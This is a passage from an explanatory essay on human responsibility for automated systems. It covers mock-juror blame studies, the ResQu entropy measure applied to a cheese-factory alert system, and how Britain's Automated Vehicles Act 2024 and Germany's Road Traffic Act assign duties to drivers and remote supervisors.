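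The participants were not experts, and nothing real was at stake. "Responsible for the crash" can also mean either that someone caused it or that they deserve blame for it. The questionnaire had separate questions about blame and punishment, but the paper gives no results for them.

### Duty, outcome and confusion between them

People's ratings follow the duty most clearly when only one driver errs. Mock jurors also gave weight to duty in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which 199 people divided the fault for harms involving generative AI among the victim, the company that deployed the system and the person who used it. Participants first said which parties had an obligation to prevent the harm and which had the capacity to do so. When they credited one party with more of these than another, they gave it at least as much fault in 84 per cent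 of cases, compared with 58 per cent if the same shares were shuffled at random. The measure combines capacity with obligation, so obligation could account for most of the effect, and the result does not necessarily conflict with Beckers' finding that ability made no difference.

To show that people respond to the outcome, a study must compare the same conduct with and without harm. The three main experiments don't allow this comparison because they all involved a crash. *They should have known better* reports two studies of a driver's accident in which blame depended mainly on negligence, while punishment also depended on the outcome. Most participants chose heavy punishment when, and only when, the driver was negligent and the outcome was bad, which is also the pattern in negligence law.

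Harm can also affect blame indirectly. In ten experiments with 2,043 people, Kneer and Skoczeń (*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*) found that participants who learned of a harmful outcome thought the harm had been more probable all along, and therefore judged the person involved more negligent. These participants confused duty with outcome by using the harm to decide whether the person had been careless.

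The attentive Robyn is probably another case of this confusion, and so are the drone supervisors who felt responsible for an unavoidable crash. Awad's participants even gave some blame to people with no duty at all. Passengers in a fully automated car that failed to avoid a pedestrian got 33 points. According to *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), earlier research explains such ratings partly by an expectation that occupants will foresee possible harm. But Awad's participants gave about 20 points even to drivers who had done nothing wrong, so only about 13 of the 33 points need a special explanation. Ratings of blame and of causing the death did not differ significantly in these experiments, which suggests that many participants did not separate the two.

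### Evidence or bias?

The best argument for taking public judgement seriously is that supervisors' duties depend partly on what other people may reasonably expect of them. Drivers and pedestrians are good judges of what they expect from each other. Negligence law reflects this. Its standard is how a reasonable person would have acted, and American courts usually leave that question to a jury. Participants who said Robyn had freely taken on the job were making the same argument about earlier choices that philosophers make, and they may have been right.

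It can even make sense to let the outcome affect a judgement of negligence. Nobes and colleagues (2023) consider whether doing so reflects hindsight bias or "more rational updating". Suppose a juror thinks that looking away on a certain road causes a crash either once in 1,000 times or once in 100,000, and that the two are equally likely. If a crash happens, the juror should consider the higher risk 100 times as likely as the lower one. The crash is therefore evidence that looking away was dangerous.

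The outcome is much weaker evidence of what the driver could have known beforehand, which is what negligence depends on. People also seem less attached to their outcome-based judgements when they can compare cases, but jurors normally see only the version that happened. In *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction*, the outcome had about half as much effect on blame when the same participants judged both a lucky and an unlucky version of events.

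The strongest reason to correct public judgement is moral. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* cites the legal theorists von Hirsch and Simester, who argue that when the state labels someone a wrongdoer, it "should get it right". People who have done no wrong are entitled not to be condemned by officials. If humans typically can't react in time, convicting a driver for failing to do so is unjust, however many people would support it.

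People can also reassign fault when nobody's conduct has changed. At first, 36 per cent of the mock jurors put some of the fault on the AI system. Nguyen and colleagues then told participants that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide it again. In 71 of the 97 cases where the AI had received a share, participants moved at least part of it to the user or the victim instead of giving all of it to the company. Much of this shift occurred because the remaining shares had to add up to 100. Even after allowing for that, the user or the victim gained extra fault in 26 of 95 cases. These users were not necessarily supervisors, but people could easily reassign a machine's share of fault to a supervisor in the same way.

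Public judgement should therefore count for a lot on what people expect of a supervisor, but much less on whether the supervisor could have met that expectation or prevented the harm. That depends on reaction times and sight lines, which most people know little about. Courts can help by having experts explain these to jurors before they decide on fault. Replacing jurors with judges would not be enough, since Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes research in which judges also showed hindsight bias.

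Awad and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may need to set safety standards for shared-control cars instead of leaving them to juries. They point out that before the 1960s, American carmakers largely escaped liability for injuries to people in their cars because the public blamed drivers for crashes. Manufacturers improved their designs only after the law required cars to protect people in a crash. Regulators also write standards before anyone knows which driver will crash, so hindsight about that crash can't distort them. This is a reason to set standards even if juries aren't lenient towards machines.

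## The control-room operator in a dairy: duty and measured influence

The studies of blame asked people for their opinions. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, also wanted to calculate how much a supervisor contributes to what a system does. In *Operator responsibility for outcomes*, they and Redlich tried this in the control room of an Israeli cheese factory and compared the result with the views of people who worked there.

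The factory keeps milk in tanks. When a sensor reports that a tank is empty, the control room gets an alert and the operator starts a cleaning cycle. The sensor is rarely wrong, but when it is, the cleaning ruins the milk still in the tank. The operator can walk to the storage area to check the tank first, but this delays production by about 15 minutes.

Vasquez and McGee failed to step in when a machine needed correcting, whereas the dairy operator causes the loss by following the machine's instructions.

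### A share of influence

The method comes from Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. For a system that gives a signal and leaves the action to a person, it defines the person's causal responsibility as

H(X|Y) / H(X)

where X is the operator's action (clean at once or not), Y is the system's signal (alert or no alert), and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of zero. H(X) is how unsure an onlooker would be about the operator's next action without seeing the control panel. H(X|Y) is how unsure the onlooker would still be after seeing the signal. The ratio is the part of the operator's behaviour that the signal doesn't explain, and the model credits that part to him.

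If the operator cleans whenever there is an alert and never otherwise, the signal explains everything he does and his share is 0. If he ignores the panel and uses his own judgement, which is unrelated to the signal, his share is 1.

H(X|Y) equals H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about the action and the signal together. The dairy study misprints the subtracted term as H(X), but the 2018 paper gives the formula correctly.

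The dairy result is a theoretical share, which analysts get by applying the formula to what a perfectly rational operator would do. They can also apply it to what a real operator did, which gives a measured share.

### Why the operator should clean at once

In the dairy, 99.975 per cent of alerts are true, so one in 4,000 is false. The operator also has his own idea of whether a tank is empty, for example because he remembers filling it, and he is right 90 per cent of the time. Cleaning a tank that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels (about $1,500 at the time), and a needless check costs 750 shekels.

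If the system raises 40,000 alerts, ten are false, and the operator doubts nine of those. He also wrongly doubts a tenth of the 39,990 true alerts, which is 3,999, so only nine of the 4,008 alerts he doubts are false. If he cleans at once every time, those nine mistakes cost the factory 45,360 shekels. If he checks every alert he doubts, the 3,999 needless checks cost about 3 million shekels. Alerts he doesn't doubt are even more likely to be true, so he should never check those either.

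He should therefore always comply with the signal. His action then depends entirely on it, so H(X|Y) and his share are both zero. Changing the price of milk makes little difference. Even if a wrongful cleaning cost 10,000 shekels, the expected loss from cleaning after an alert he doubts would be about 22 shekels, compared with 748 for checking.

The sensor's reliability matters much more. The table shows the expected costs, in shekels, when the operator doubts an alert.

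| Alerts that are false | Chance that a doubted alert is false | Cost of cleaning at once | Cost of checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.025% (the dairy) | 0.2% | 11 | 748 |
| 1% | 8.3% | 420 | 688 |
| 2% | 15.5% | 782 | 634 |
| 5% | 32.1% | 1,620 | 509 |

The two costs are equal when about 1.6 per cent of alerts are false. Above that, an operator who doubts an alert should go and look. (This assumes that a check costs nothing if it saves the milk. If every check costs 750 shekels, the threshold is 1.9 per cent.)

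Once he starts checking, the signal no longer fully determines what he does, and his share rises above zero. Suppose 2 per cent of alerts are false, half of sensor readings are alerts, and he never cleans without one. He doubts and checks 11.6 per cent of alerts. H(X|Y) is 0.26 bits and H(X) is 0.99 bits, so his share is 26 per cent.

That number depends heavily on which readings the analyst counts. If only one reading in a hundred is an alert, the same operator, treating alerts in the same way, has a share of 7 per cent. The zero for the real dairy does not depend on this choice, but any figure above zero does, so quoting one in a dispute without saying which readings it averages over would be risky.

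### Whom the staff held responsible

Douer and colleagues described three incidents to a control-room operator, a shift supervisor, the quality assurance manager, the chief financial officer and a production worker. In the first, an operator obeyed a false alert and the factory lost 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. In the second, the operator was tired at the end of a shift and obeyed a false alert about a tank he had filled hours earlier, wasting about 400 litres worth 2,000 shekels. In the third, the operator was alone in the control room and doubted an alert because he thought he had filled the tank only two hours before. He went to check and found the tank empty, and the lost time cost the factory 750 shekels.

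| Respondent | Obeys, loses 10,000 | Obeys, loses 2,000 | Checks, loses 750 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | Low responsibility | Low | Low |
| Shift supervisor | Full | Partial | Responsible for the delay |
| Chief financial officer | Full | Partial | Responsible for the delay |
| Quality assurance manager | Full | Partial | Low |
| Production worker | Full | Full | Responsible for the delay |

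According to the model, the operator did exactly what he should have done in the first two incidents. Every respondent except the one who did the same job still held him at least partly responsible. The shift supervisor and the two managers were more lenient about the second incident, in which the loss was smaller and the alert was more plausible. Their answers don't show which of these differences made them more lenient.

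Under the model, the operator made a mistake in the third incident, because even a doubted alert is true about 99.8 per cent of the time. Most respondents nevertheless thought he had acted correctly. The quality assurance manager said she always prefers a check if there is any doubt, even at a minor cost, a policy that would be sensible for a less reliable sensor.

Five opinions prove very little, and Douer and colleagues call them anecdotal. The word "responsible" also makes them hard to interpret. The production worker said that control-room operators are in general fully responsible for such mistakes, which sounds like a remark about whose job it is to manage the tanks. The calculation measures only influence, so it can't refute a claim about job duties.

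### The measure in the laboratory

Real people are not perfectly rational, so Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether the model predicts their behaviour. Sixty students played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be taller, though the heights overlapped. A red or green square showed an automated system's classification, and the student then accepted or rejected the item. The researchers varied how hard the rectangles were to tell apart and whether the system classified 87 or 69 per cent of items correctly.

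| Student's own ability | System | Predicted share | Measured share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Worse | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Better | 12% | 46% |
| High | Worse | 87% | 85% |
| High | Better | 47% | 60% |

In a second experiment, 30 students with low ability used two systems that were equally good at telling items apart. One was set to flag defects so readily that it also flagged 65 per cent of the intact items. The model predicted that students would rely much less on this system, so that their own share of the influence would be 73 per cent. The measured share was 85 per cent. For the other system, the predicted share was again 12 per cent and the measured share was 43 per cent.

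Predicted and measured shares correlated at 0.98 across the six conditions, so the model ranks the conditions well, but a correlation can be high even when the predicted values are wrong. Students with low ability and a good system had three to four times their predicted share because they trusted themselves too much. They would have done better to copy the red and green squares and ignore the rectangles.

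The machine's advantage is much larger in the dairy than in the experiments. A straight line through the six results gives a measured share of about 37 per cent where the model predicts zero. No experiment tested a system as reliable as the dairy's sensor, so the figure is only a rough guide. But the model's prediction of zero is for an ideal operator, and a real one may well walk to the storage area more often than he should.

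The laboratory results only partly support the idea that outsiders are harsher. Douer and colleagues write that people at the dairy tended to assign more responsibility to others than to themselves, and that their earlier study had found the same. In that study, however, students rated another person in their situation much as they rated themselves. In a later experiment, reported in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2022) put 60 students in pairs, with one doing the task and the other watching. With the better system, the students doing the task rated their own responsibility at 2.5 out of 7, and the watchers rated it at 3.1. With the worse system, the ratings were 4.5 and 4.2. Overall, the two roles did not differ significantly. The watchers adjusted too little for the quality of the system, and the dairy's managers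 may have made the same mistake.

### One ruined tank

The model gives an average over many events, but blame usually concerns only one. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that the model doesn't evaluate a person's responsibility for a single past event.

The "pivotality" model, a rival measure that Douer and Meyer discuss, gives a person's responsibility for a known outcome as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for that person's action to make the difference. In the first dairy incident, N is zero because the operator would have found the milk if he had gone to look, without anything else changing. His responsibility is therefore 1, the maximum, whereas the ResQu model gives him 0.

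Both numbers are correct. Over thousands of alerts an ideal operator adds nothing to what the sensor determines, but on this occasion his action decided whether the milk survived. The difference test also concerns this occasion, but its result depends on his duty, which can't be determined from entropy. If his duty was to clean when the alert came, he did so and the milk was lost anyway. If it was to check any alert he doubted, and he doubted this one, checking would have saved the milk.

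In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer later proposed two measures for single events. The first estimates what share of the information behind a decision came from the person rather than the machine. The second scores how reasonable the person's action was, given everything they knew at the time. In their example, a system reports a fault but the person sees strong signs that nothing is wrong. Combining the two sources gives an 8 per cent chance of a fault. The person contributed 79 per cent of the information, and ignoring the warning gets the top reasonableness score of 1, even though there was a fault.

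This is much closer to what blame requires, because it measures the decision against what the person knew, not how things turned out. The paper suggests applying it to the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion to a rogue trader in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its risk systems. The chief executive and the two heads of the equities business resigned. Whether the staff were unreasonable to ignore the warning depends on how many of the system's warnings were false and how well the staff could have spotted fraud without the system.

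The reasonableness score has a technical flaw. It changes with the unit of money because it compares exponentials of the expected payoffs. In the dairy, checking a doubted alert costs about 737 shekels more on average than cleaning at once. The check scores practically 0 when payoffs are in shekels, but 0.48 when they are in thousands of shekels. The score still identifies the best action, but how badly it rates the others depends partly on the units.

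*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) instead assigns blameworthiness for a specific outcome according to what each party could have known, and discounts it based on the expected costs of the action taken and of the alternative. This seems like the right kind of approach for the dairy, since the operator could have saved the milk only by following a policy that would have cost the factory far more than it saved.

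### A zero share and a breached duty

Suppose the dairy had told its operators to check when a tank was last filled before cleaning it. An operator who never checks and starts cleaning at every alert has a measured share of zero. So does one who sets a program to click "clean" for him and falls asleep. A zero share can't excuse these operators, because it results from ignoring their duty.

The same goes for supervisors of cars. A safety driver who never intervenes has no measured influence on the driving, whether she is watching closely and has nothing to correct or is watching television. To tell these cases apart, an investigator has to compare what she did with what an attentive person could have done. Contributing nothing is some evidence of a breach if an attentive person could have contributed something, but if even an ideal supervisor could have added nothing, the fault is more likely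 in the role than in the person.

Even an ideal supervisor's share can be misleading, because entropy reflects how often she changes what the machine does but not how much is at stake. If a car brakes on one occasion in ten and an attentive supervisor corrects it once in 100,000, her share is about 0.04 per cent, though each correction might save a life. An employer would be seriously mistaken to conclude from this that she had no real job. Unlike in a test car, the stakes in the dairy are low enough for an average to be a fair guide.

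The model also takes the division of work as given. It can show that the operator adds nothing under the present arrangement, but not whether the factory should have arranged the work differently, for instance by fitting a second sensor.

### Duty without authority

A person can have a duty without the authority to carry it out. Douer and Meyer call this a responsibility-authority double bind. The idea goes back to 1980s research on computer advisers, whose users had to filter out bad advice with little help in telling it from good.

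Douer and Meyer add that someone with full authority may still have almost no influence. They give the example, from the debate over autonomous weapons, of an operator who sits in a closed room and presses a button to authorise firing whenever a light comes on. He can refuse, but he knows nothing that would give him a reason to. Their calculations also suggest that a person's measured influence is the same whether a system waits for approval or goes ahead unless the person stops it, provided that time is not a factor and the person has the same information either way.

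A supervisor without authority needs permission to act, but more authority would not help the man in the closed room, who needs information or a different job.

The dairy operator has formal authority to leave the control room and look. But three of the five respondents held him responsible for the delay when he did, and most of them held him fully responsible for the milk when he didn't. If managers acted on those views, he would be at fault either way, at least whenever the sensor or his own suspicion turned out to be wrong, and his authority to check would be mainly formal.

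People seem to take some account of authority when they judge responsibility. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* described a legal decision, and ratings of the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 3.87 out of 7 as AI did more of the work. But the human also had less authority in the scenarios where AI did more, so it is unclear which change affected the ratings.

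Douer and Meyer suggest showing both supervisors and their managers how accurate the machine is and how much the human adds. This could correct the dairy managers' impression that a careful operator would have caught the error. It could also discourage supervisors from interfering just to feel useful, which Douer and Meyer expect some to do when a machine is much better than they are. They think others will lose the motivation to act when they should.

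The dairy could also resolve this dilemma by deciding in advance which mistakes it will accept. If operators always clean at once, wrongful cleanings cost it an average of 1.26 shekels per alert. A factory that accepts this cost can tell its operators to comply, and then has no grounds to blame one who cleans in response to a rare false alert. If it wants operators to check doubtful alerts first, it has to accept the delays.

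## British and German law on drivers and remote supervisors

Lawmakers in Britain and Germany have decided in advance which mistakes a person must answer for when her car drives itself. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out what she must do and which offences she can't be guilty of while the car is driving, though most of the Act is not yet in force. Germany amended its Road Traffic Act (Straßenverkehrsgesetz) in 2017 for automated cars with a driver on board and in 2021 for cars without one. Both countries let the person at the wheel look away from the road, but German law expects her to notice more while she does.

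### The British user-in-charge

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses a "self-driving test" instead of the SAE levels. A car passes if it can travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it or monitoring it in order to intervene. The transport secretary authorises particular features for particular places and conditions, such as motorways in daylight. A car that needs someone to watch it fails, however well it drives. Vasquez's prototype and McGee's Tesla would both have failed, so under the Act Vasquez and McGee would still have had all the duties of an ordinary driver.

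Some authorised features can handle only part of a journey. A driver who switches one on becomes the "user-in-charge", someone who is in the car and in a position to control it but is not doing so. She then commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) list dangerous and careless driving under the Road Traffic Act 1988 among the offences covered. The immunity also matters for minor offences such as speeding or running a red light, because many of these are strict liability offences. Without it, she could be guilty of passing a red light that she had no duty to look at.

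She keeps the duties that the car can't perform for her. She has to insure it, keep it roadworthy, secure any load, make sure children wear seat belts, park legally and pay tolls. She must also hold a licence, be fit to drive, and stay awake and in the driving seat, and she may not use a mobile phone. If she climbs into the back while the car is moving, she commits a new offence of using a vehicle with nobody in a position to control it. The offence is more serious if the car then kills or badly injures someone.

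The immunity can continue after she takes the wheel. Suppose the car approaches a queue of traffic much too fast and she grabs the wheel one second before it hits the last vehicle. She is driving when it crashes, but she is not guilty if the crash results from what the car did earlier, unless it also results from her own driving falling below the standard of a careful and competent driver. This rule is close to the difference test. It protects someone who takes over too late to help, whereas the studies of blame suggest that a jury might not.

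### When the car asks for help

The user-in-charge has one duty connected with the driving itself, which is to respond to a transition demand. This is the car's demand that she take control within a set time, called the transition period. The transport secretary has to set requirements designed to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that:

- anyone who might legally be the user can perceive the demand, including people with disabilities
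- the period is long enough for her to prepare and take over
- the car keeps driving safely and legally in the meantime
- the car alerts her again when the period ends
- the car copes safely if she does nothing.

The Act doesn't say how long the period should be. It largely follows *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a report by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, the two public bodies that advise on law reform in Great Britain. The commissions found no clear evidence on how long people need to take over, though reviews suggested that ten seconds may be adequate. At 70 mph a car covers about 313 metres in that time. Ten seconds is several times the average first response in the takeover research, but some studies found averages well above ten seconds. The commissions therefore wanted the developer to justify the period it chooses and a regulator to check the reasoning. The government's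 consultation on safety principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), left the safety of the handover to later rules.

The user keeps her immunity throughout the transition period. If she has not taken over when it ends, she loses immunity for whatever happens next. The Department for Transport says she is then "responsible for the outcome of not taking back control", which goes further than the Act. The Act treats her as the driver but judges her by what she actually did, and attributes the car's behaviour to her only if she caused it, so losing immunity does not in itself make her guilty of an offence.

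Suppose she has fallen asleep and sleeps through the car's demand until the transition period runs out. The car stops in its lane, as designed, and a lorry hits it from behind. A prosecutor could charge her, but would still have to show that sleeping through the demand was an offence. If the car had instead swerved into the next lane, breaching its own safety requirements, she would regain her immunity for what the swerve caused.

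To rely on the immunity in court, a defendant must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and that no transition period had expired. If she claims that the car mishandled her failure to respond, she only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and prosecutors must then disprove the claim beyond reasonable doubt. She will usually need the car's records for this, and if the car recorded little, she could be unable to prove a good defence. In their full report, the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission noted that a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping required cars to record the time, but not the location, of every activation and transition demand. They recommended recording the location too, and warned that the collision detectors in early systems might not register a crash with a pedestrian or cyclist.

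### Why the British user need not watch

The commissions consulted for two years and received 404 written responses. Many respondents raised the "problem of passivity", the finding that people are worse at monitoring a task than at performing it. The worst case is a system that fails often enough to be dangerous but too rarely to keep its supervisor alert. The commissions concluded that the law should not make unrealistic demands on human attention, and that someone allowed to look away can't be accountable for failing to notice a problem.

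The commissions used an example from the SAE standard to distinguish monitoring from receptivity. A person can respond to a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without watching it beforehand. Similarly, a user who is reading can still respond to a loud alert to take over and a vibrating seat. The commissions also reasoned that manufacturers would have less incentive to build cars that don't need watching if cars that do had the same legal status.

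Some responses favoured exceptions for events that any user ought to notice. The SAE standard expects a Level 3 user to respond to an evident failure such as a burst tyre, French law requires a response to emergency vehicles, and German law requires a response to "obvious circumstances". The commissions rejected all three. They argued that even attentive drivers often fail to control a car after a tyre bursts, and that a user may not hear a siren because of loud music or hearing loss, which affects about one in six people in the UK.

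The full report argues for a sharp line on the grounds that "humans either pay attention or they do not". This is doubtful as a psychological claim, since some drivers in the Volvo experiments watched the obstacle without expecting to act. It makes more sense as a rule for drivers, because they have to know whether they may read a book.

The sharp line appears to protect even a user who looks up from her book, sees that the car is about to hit a cyclist, has ample time to brake and goes back to reading. Her immunity depends on whether the feature was on, not on what she saw. She deserves blame because she knew she could prevent the harm, even though she may have committed no driving offence.

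The distinction between driver assistance and self-driving also works only if drivers know which one they are using. The Act makes it an offence to market driver assistance in a way likely to confuse people about whether a car can drive itself. According to *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, regulations will reserve terms such as "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous driving" for approved cars from 7 January 2027. Tesla's name "Full Self-Driving" contains one of these terms. "Autopilot" is not on the list, but the broader offence covers misleading business communications whatever words they use.

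### The companies behind the British car

Every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, normally its manufacturer or software developer. This company is responsible for how the car drives and for making sure it keeps passing the self-driving test. The company must be competent, reputable and financially sound, and its name goes on a public register.

If the car does something that would be an offence for a human driver, the government treats it as a regulatory matter. It can order the company to correct the problem, compensate road users or pay a penalty, which regulations may link to turnover. It can also restrict, suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. The commissions wanted the emphasis on finding out what happened and preventing a repeat.

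The company can commit a crime by giving regulators false safety information or withholding information they need. The offence is more serious if it leads to a death or serious injury. Senior managers can also be liable. So can the person the company nominates to answer for its information, though that person has a defence if they took all reasonable precautions. This would partly fill the gap left by the Tempe case, where no court examined Uber's decisions. A developer would risk prosecution if it knew its software couldn't anticipate jaywalkers and concealed this when applying for authorisation, but would face only regulatory sanctions if it reported the weakness and misjudged the danger.

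A car that can complete a whole journey without a user-in-charge also needs a licensed operator, whose job is somewhat like a bus company's. The operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. It must also know where its vehicles are, and insure and maintain them. The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission expected staff in remote centres to answer alerts from vehicles that had broken down, crashed or met something they couldn't handle, but not to monitor the road. If the operator's failure is the sole cause of a traffic infraction, the government can penalise the operator but not the self-driving entity.

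### How much of the British Act applies

As of December 2026, Britain has no users-in-charge. None of Part 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which contains the power to authorise cars, was in force according to the revised text current to June 2026. That power also can't be used until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. The transport minister Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament that the government would put the statement to a vote in 2027. The government plans to implement the rest of the Act the same year, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*.

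The government brought in the rules on passenger services first, introducing permits on 15 May 2026 for automated taxi and bus services, which can run with or without a safety driver. Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* notes that the section on civil sanctions for breaking the permit rules did not take effect at the same time.

Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September, but they used the older licensing system for private hire cars. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that this system requires a licensed driver who stays ready to intervene and is legally responsible throughout the journey. At the time, no operator in London had completed the first stage of the new permit process. A month later, the London Assembly Transport Committee's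 *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported that no fully driverless passenger service had yet launched in Europe. The drivers in Wayve's cars therefore have much the same job as Vasquez had, except that they carry passengers.

### The German driver who may look away

Germany's 2017 amendment covers "highly or fully automated" driving functions, which correspond roughly to SAE Level 3. The person who switches one on is still legally the driver, even though she isn't steering. Section 1b of the Road Traffic Act allows her to turn her attention away from the traffic and the controls, provided she remains alert enough to take over. She must take over without undue delay if the system asks her to, or if she recognises, or obvious circumstances should make her recognise, that the conditions for using the system as intended no longer exist.

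The manufacturer's description of the system sets the conditions in which it can be used. If the description excludes heavy rain and it starts raining heavily, the driver has to take over even if the car doesn't alert her. Lawyers also cite other drivers sounding their horns, or the car braking hard for no apparent reason, as signs that she must take over.

It is harder to say to whom the circumstances must be obvious. Roadworks a hundred metres ahead are obvious to a driver who is watching the road, but one who is reading won't see them. If the law meant obvious to a driver who is watching, the permission to look away would be worth little, because anyone who used it would risk missing something she was supposed to see. It makes more sense to ask what a driver who is reading would notice, such as noise, jolts or a sudden change in the weather. Even on that reading of the law, a court has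 to decide after a crash how loud the rain was and how absorbing a book the driver was entitled to read, and hindsight tends to distort such judgements.

One clear advantage of the German rule is that it covers a user who sees that the car is malfunctioning and returns to her book. A narrower rule that required users to act only on what they had actually noticed would also cover her, without putting people who had noticed nothing at legal risk, but prosecutors would often struggle to prove what a user saw.

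The two countries also differ on how quickly a driver must respond to a takeover request. A British user who keeps reading until three seconds before the transition period ends still has her immunity. A German driver has to take over without undue delay, so she can't use the warning time to keep reading.

### The German technical supervisor

Germany's 2021 amendment to its Road Traffic Act allows vehicles with no driver to run in approved areas of the public road network. Each vehicle must have a technical supervisor (Technische Aufsicht), a natural person who can be far away. The supervisor can switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres, but does not steer.

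Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane and an automated vehicle can pass only by crossing a solid white line. The automated vehicle stops, because it may not break traffic rules on its own initiative. It proposes a way around and sends the supervisor data about the scene. She approves the manoeuvre if the data allow her to judge it and it wouldn't endanger traffic, and the vehicle then carries it out. The vehicle must also check any manoeuvre that she specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry it out and must bring itself to a safe stop.

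Section 1f gives her four duties:

1. approve a suitable alternative manoeuvre when the vehicle requests one
2. switch off the automated driving at once when the vehicle indicates that this is necessary
3. assess the vehicle's signals about its own condition and take any safety measures they call for
4. contact the passengers immediately if the vehicle has put itself into a safe stop, and take the measures needed to protect traffic.

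Each of the remote supervisor's duties begins with a signal from the vehicle. She doesn't have to watch the road, so she can supervise several vehicles at once. This avoids the problem of staying vigilant for long periods, but she can't correct an error the vehicle hasn't detected. If the vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian and sends no alert, she hasn't breached any of these duties.

A German regulation of 2022 required remote supervisors to have an engineering degree or a state-certified technician's qualification in a field such as vehicle or electrical engineering, along with training on the vehicle and a driving licence. An engineer is well placed to interpret fault signals, but may be no better than an experienced bus driver at judging whether it is safe to pass a parked van. The British Act sets no such qualifications. It puts the duty to respond on the licensed operator and leaves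 the details to regulations.

German law also makes the vehicle's keeper responsible for ensuring that the supervisor's tasks are done. The keeper (Halter) is whoever runs the vehicle at their own expense and decides how to use it, usually its owner. A transport company acting as keeper can employ supervisors or contract the work out, but it cannot argue that nobody was responsible for the tasks. The keeper must also have the automated systems maintained. The manufacturer has separate duties, including assessing the vehicle's risks, protecting it against hacking and offering training.

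### Paying victims without finding a breach

Under section 7 of Germany's Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a motor vehicle must pay compensation if its operation kills or injures someone or damages property. This applies even if the keeper, the driver and the supervisor did nothing wrong, so a victim's compensation doesn't depend on whether anyone breached these duties. Germany introduced this strict liability in 1909, when people were worried about cars in general.

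The keeper can avoid paying if the accident was caused by force majeure, an extraordinary outside event such as a natural disaster. Until 2002 the exception also covered accidents that even an extremely careful driver could not have avoided, unless a defect in the vehicle had caused them. Under the present rule, the keeper has to pay if the car hits a child who runs out from behind a van, even if no driver could have stopped. When software misses a pedestrian, the vehicle itself has failed, so neither rule would excuse the keeper.

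A victim's own carelessness can reduce the payment. The total is normally capped at 5 million euros for all the deaths and injuries in one accident, but lawmakers doubled the cap to 10 million for accidents caused by automated driving. Vehicles that can't exceed 20 km/h are normally exempt from keeper liability. This would have exempted many driverless shuttles, so the 2021 amendment removed the exemption for driverless vehicles while they are driving themselves.

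In practice the keeper's compulsory insurance pays, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer. A driver is liable alongside the keeper unless she shows she was not at fault. A technical supervisor isn't a driver, so anyone who sues her must prove fault under the ordinary rules, but the keeper's insurance must cover her too. A breach of duty can still matter for damages above the ceiling, because general negligence law does not cap them.

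Britain reaches a similar result through the insurer. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim without anyone having to prove fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Philosophers who defend no-fault payment discuss whether it is fair to make people pay when they did nothing wrong.

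### One crash under both systems

A woman is reading a paperback while her car drives itself on a motorway, using an approved feature under the conditions its manufacturer intended. A motorcyclist has broken down in her lane. The car doesn't detect him, gives no warning, and hits him, breaking his pelvis. The British column assumes that the 2024 Act is fully in force.

| | Britain | Germany |
| --- | --- | --- |
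| Is the reader punished? | No. She was the user-in-charge and had received no transition demand. | No, unless obvious circumstances should have made her take over. |
| Who pays the motorcyclist? | The car's insurer, without proof of fault | The keeper, through the insurer, without proof of fault |
| Who pays if the reader is hurt too? | The same insurer | Not the keeper. She needs her own accident cover or a claim against someone at fault, such as the manufacturer. |
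| Who must fix the fault? | The authorised self-driving entity, and the government can suspend the car's authorisation | The manufacturer, and the federal vehicle authority can order a recall |

The motorcyclist receives compensation in both countries, whatever the woman was doing. The two countries treat her own injuries differently because Britain's 2018 Act also covers insured people in the car, while German keeper liability excludes anyone who was helping to operate the vehicle, including its driver.

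If other drivers had been sounding their horns for half a minute before the crash, the German prosecutor would have a case. The driver might be guilty of negligently causing bodily harm if she should have realised that something was wrong and could have prevented the crash by taking over. The British prosecutor would still have no case, because a horn is not a transition demand.

If the car had been a driverless taxi, the payment would be the same, but there would be fewer people to suspect. The British operator's remote staff and the German technical supervisor would have had nothing to respond to. An investigator would have to ask the company that built the system why the car didn't detect a motorcycle.

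If the crash happened in Britain today, the woman would be a driver, because the government hasn't authorised any cars under the Act. Reading at the wheel would be a serious breach of her duty to watch the road, and she could be convicted of dangerous or careless driving. Whether someone in her position has done wrong therefore depends on a minister's decision about the car as well as on their own behaviour. This lets her know in advance whether she may read, though the distinction may seem arbitrary.

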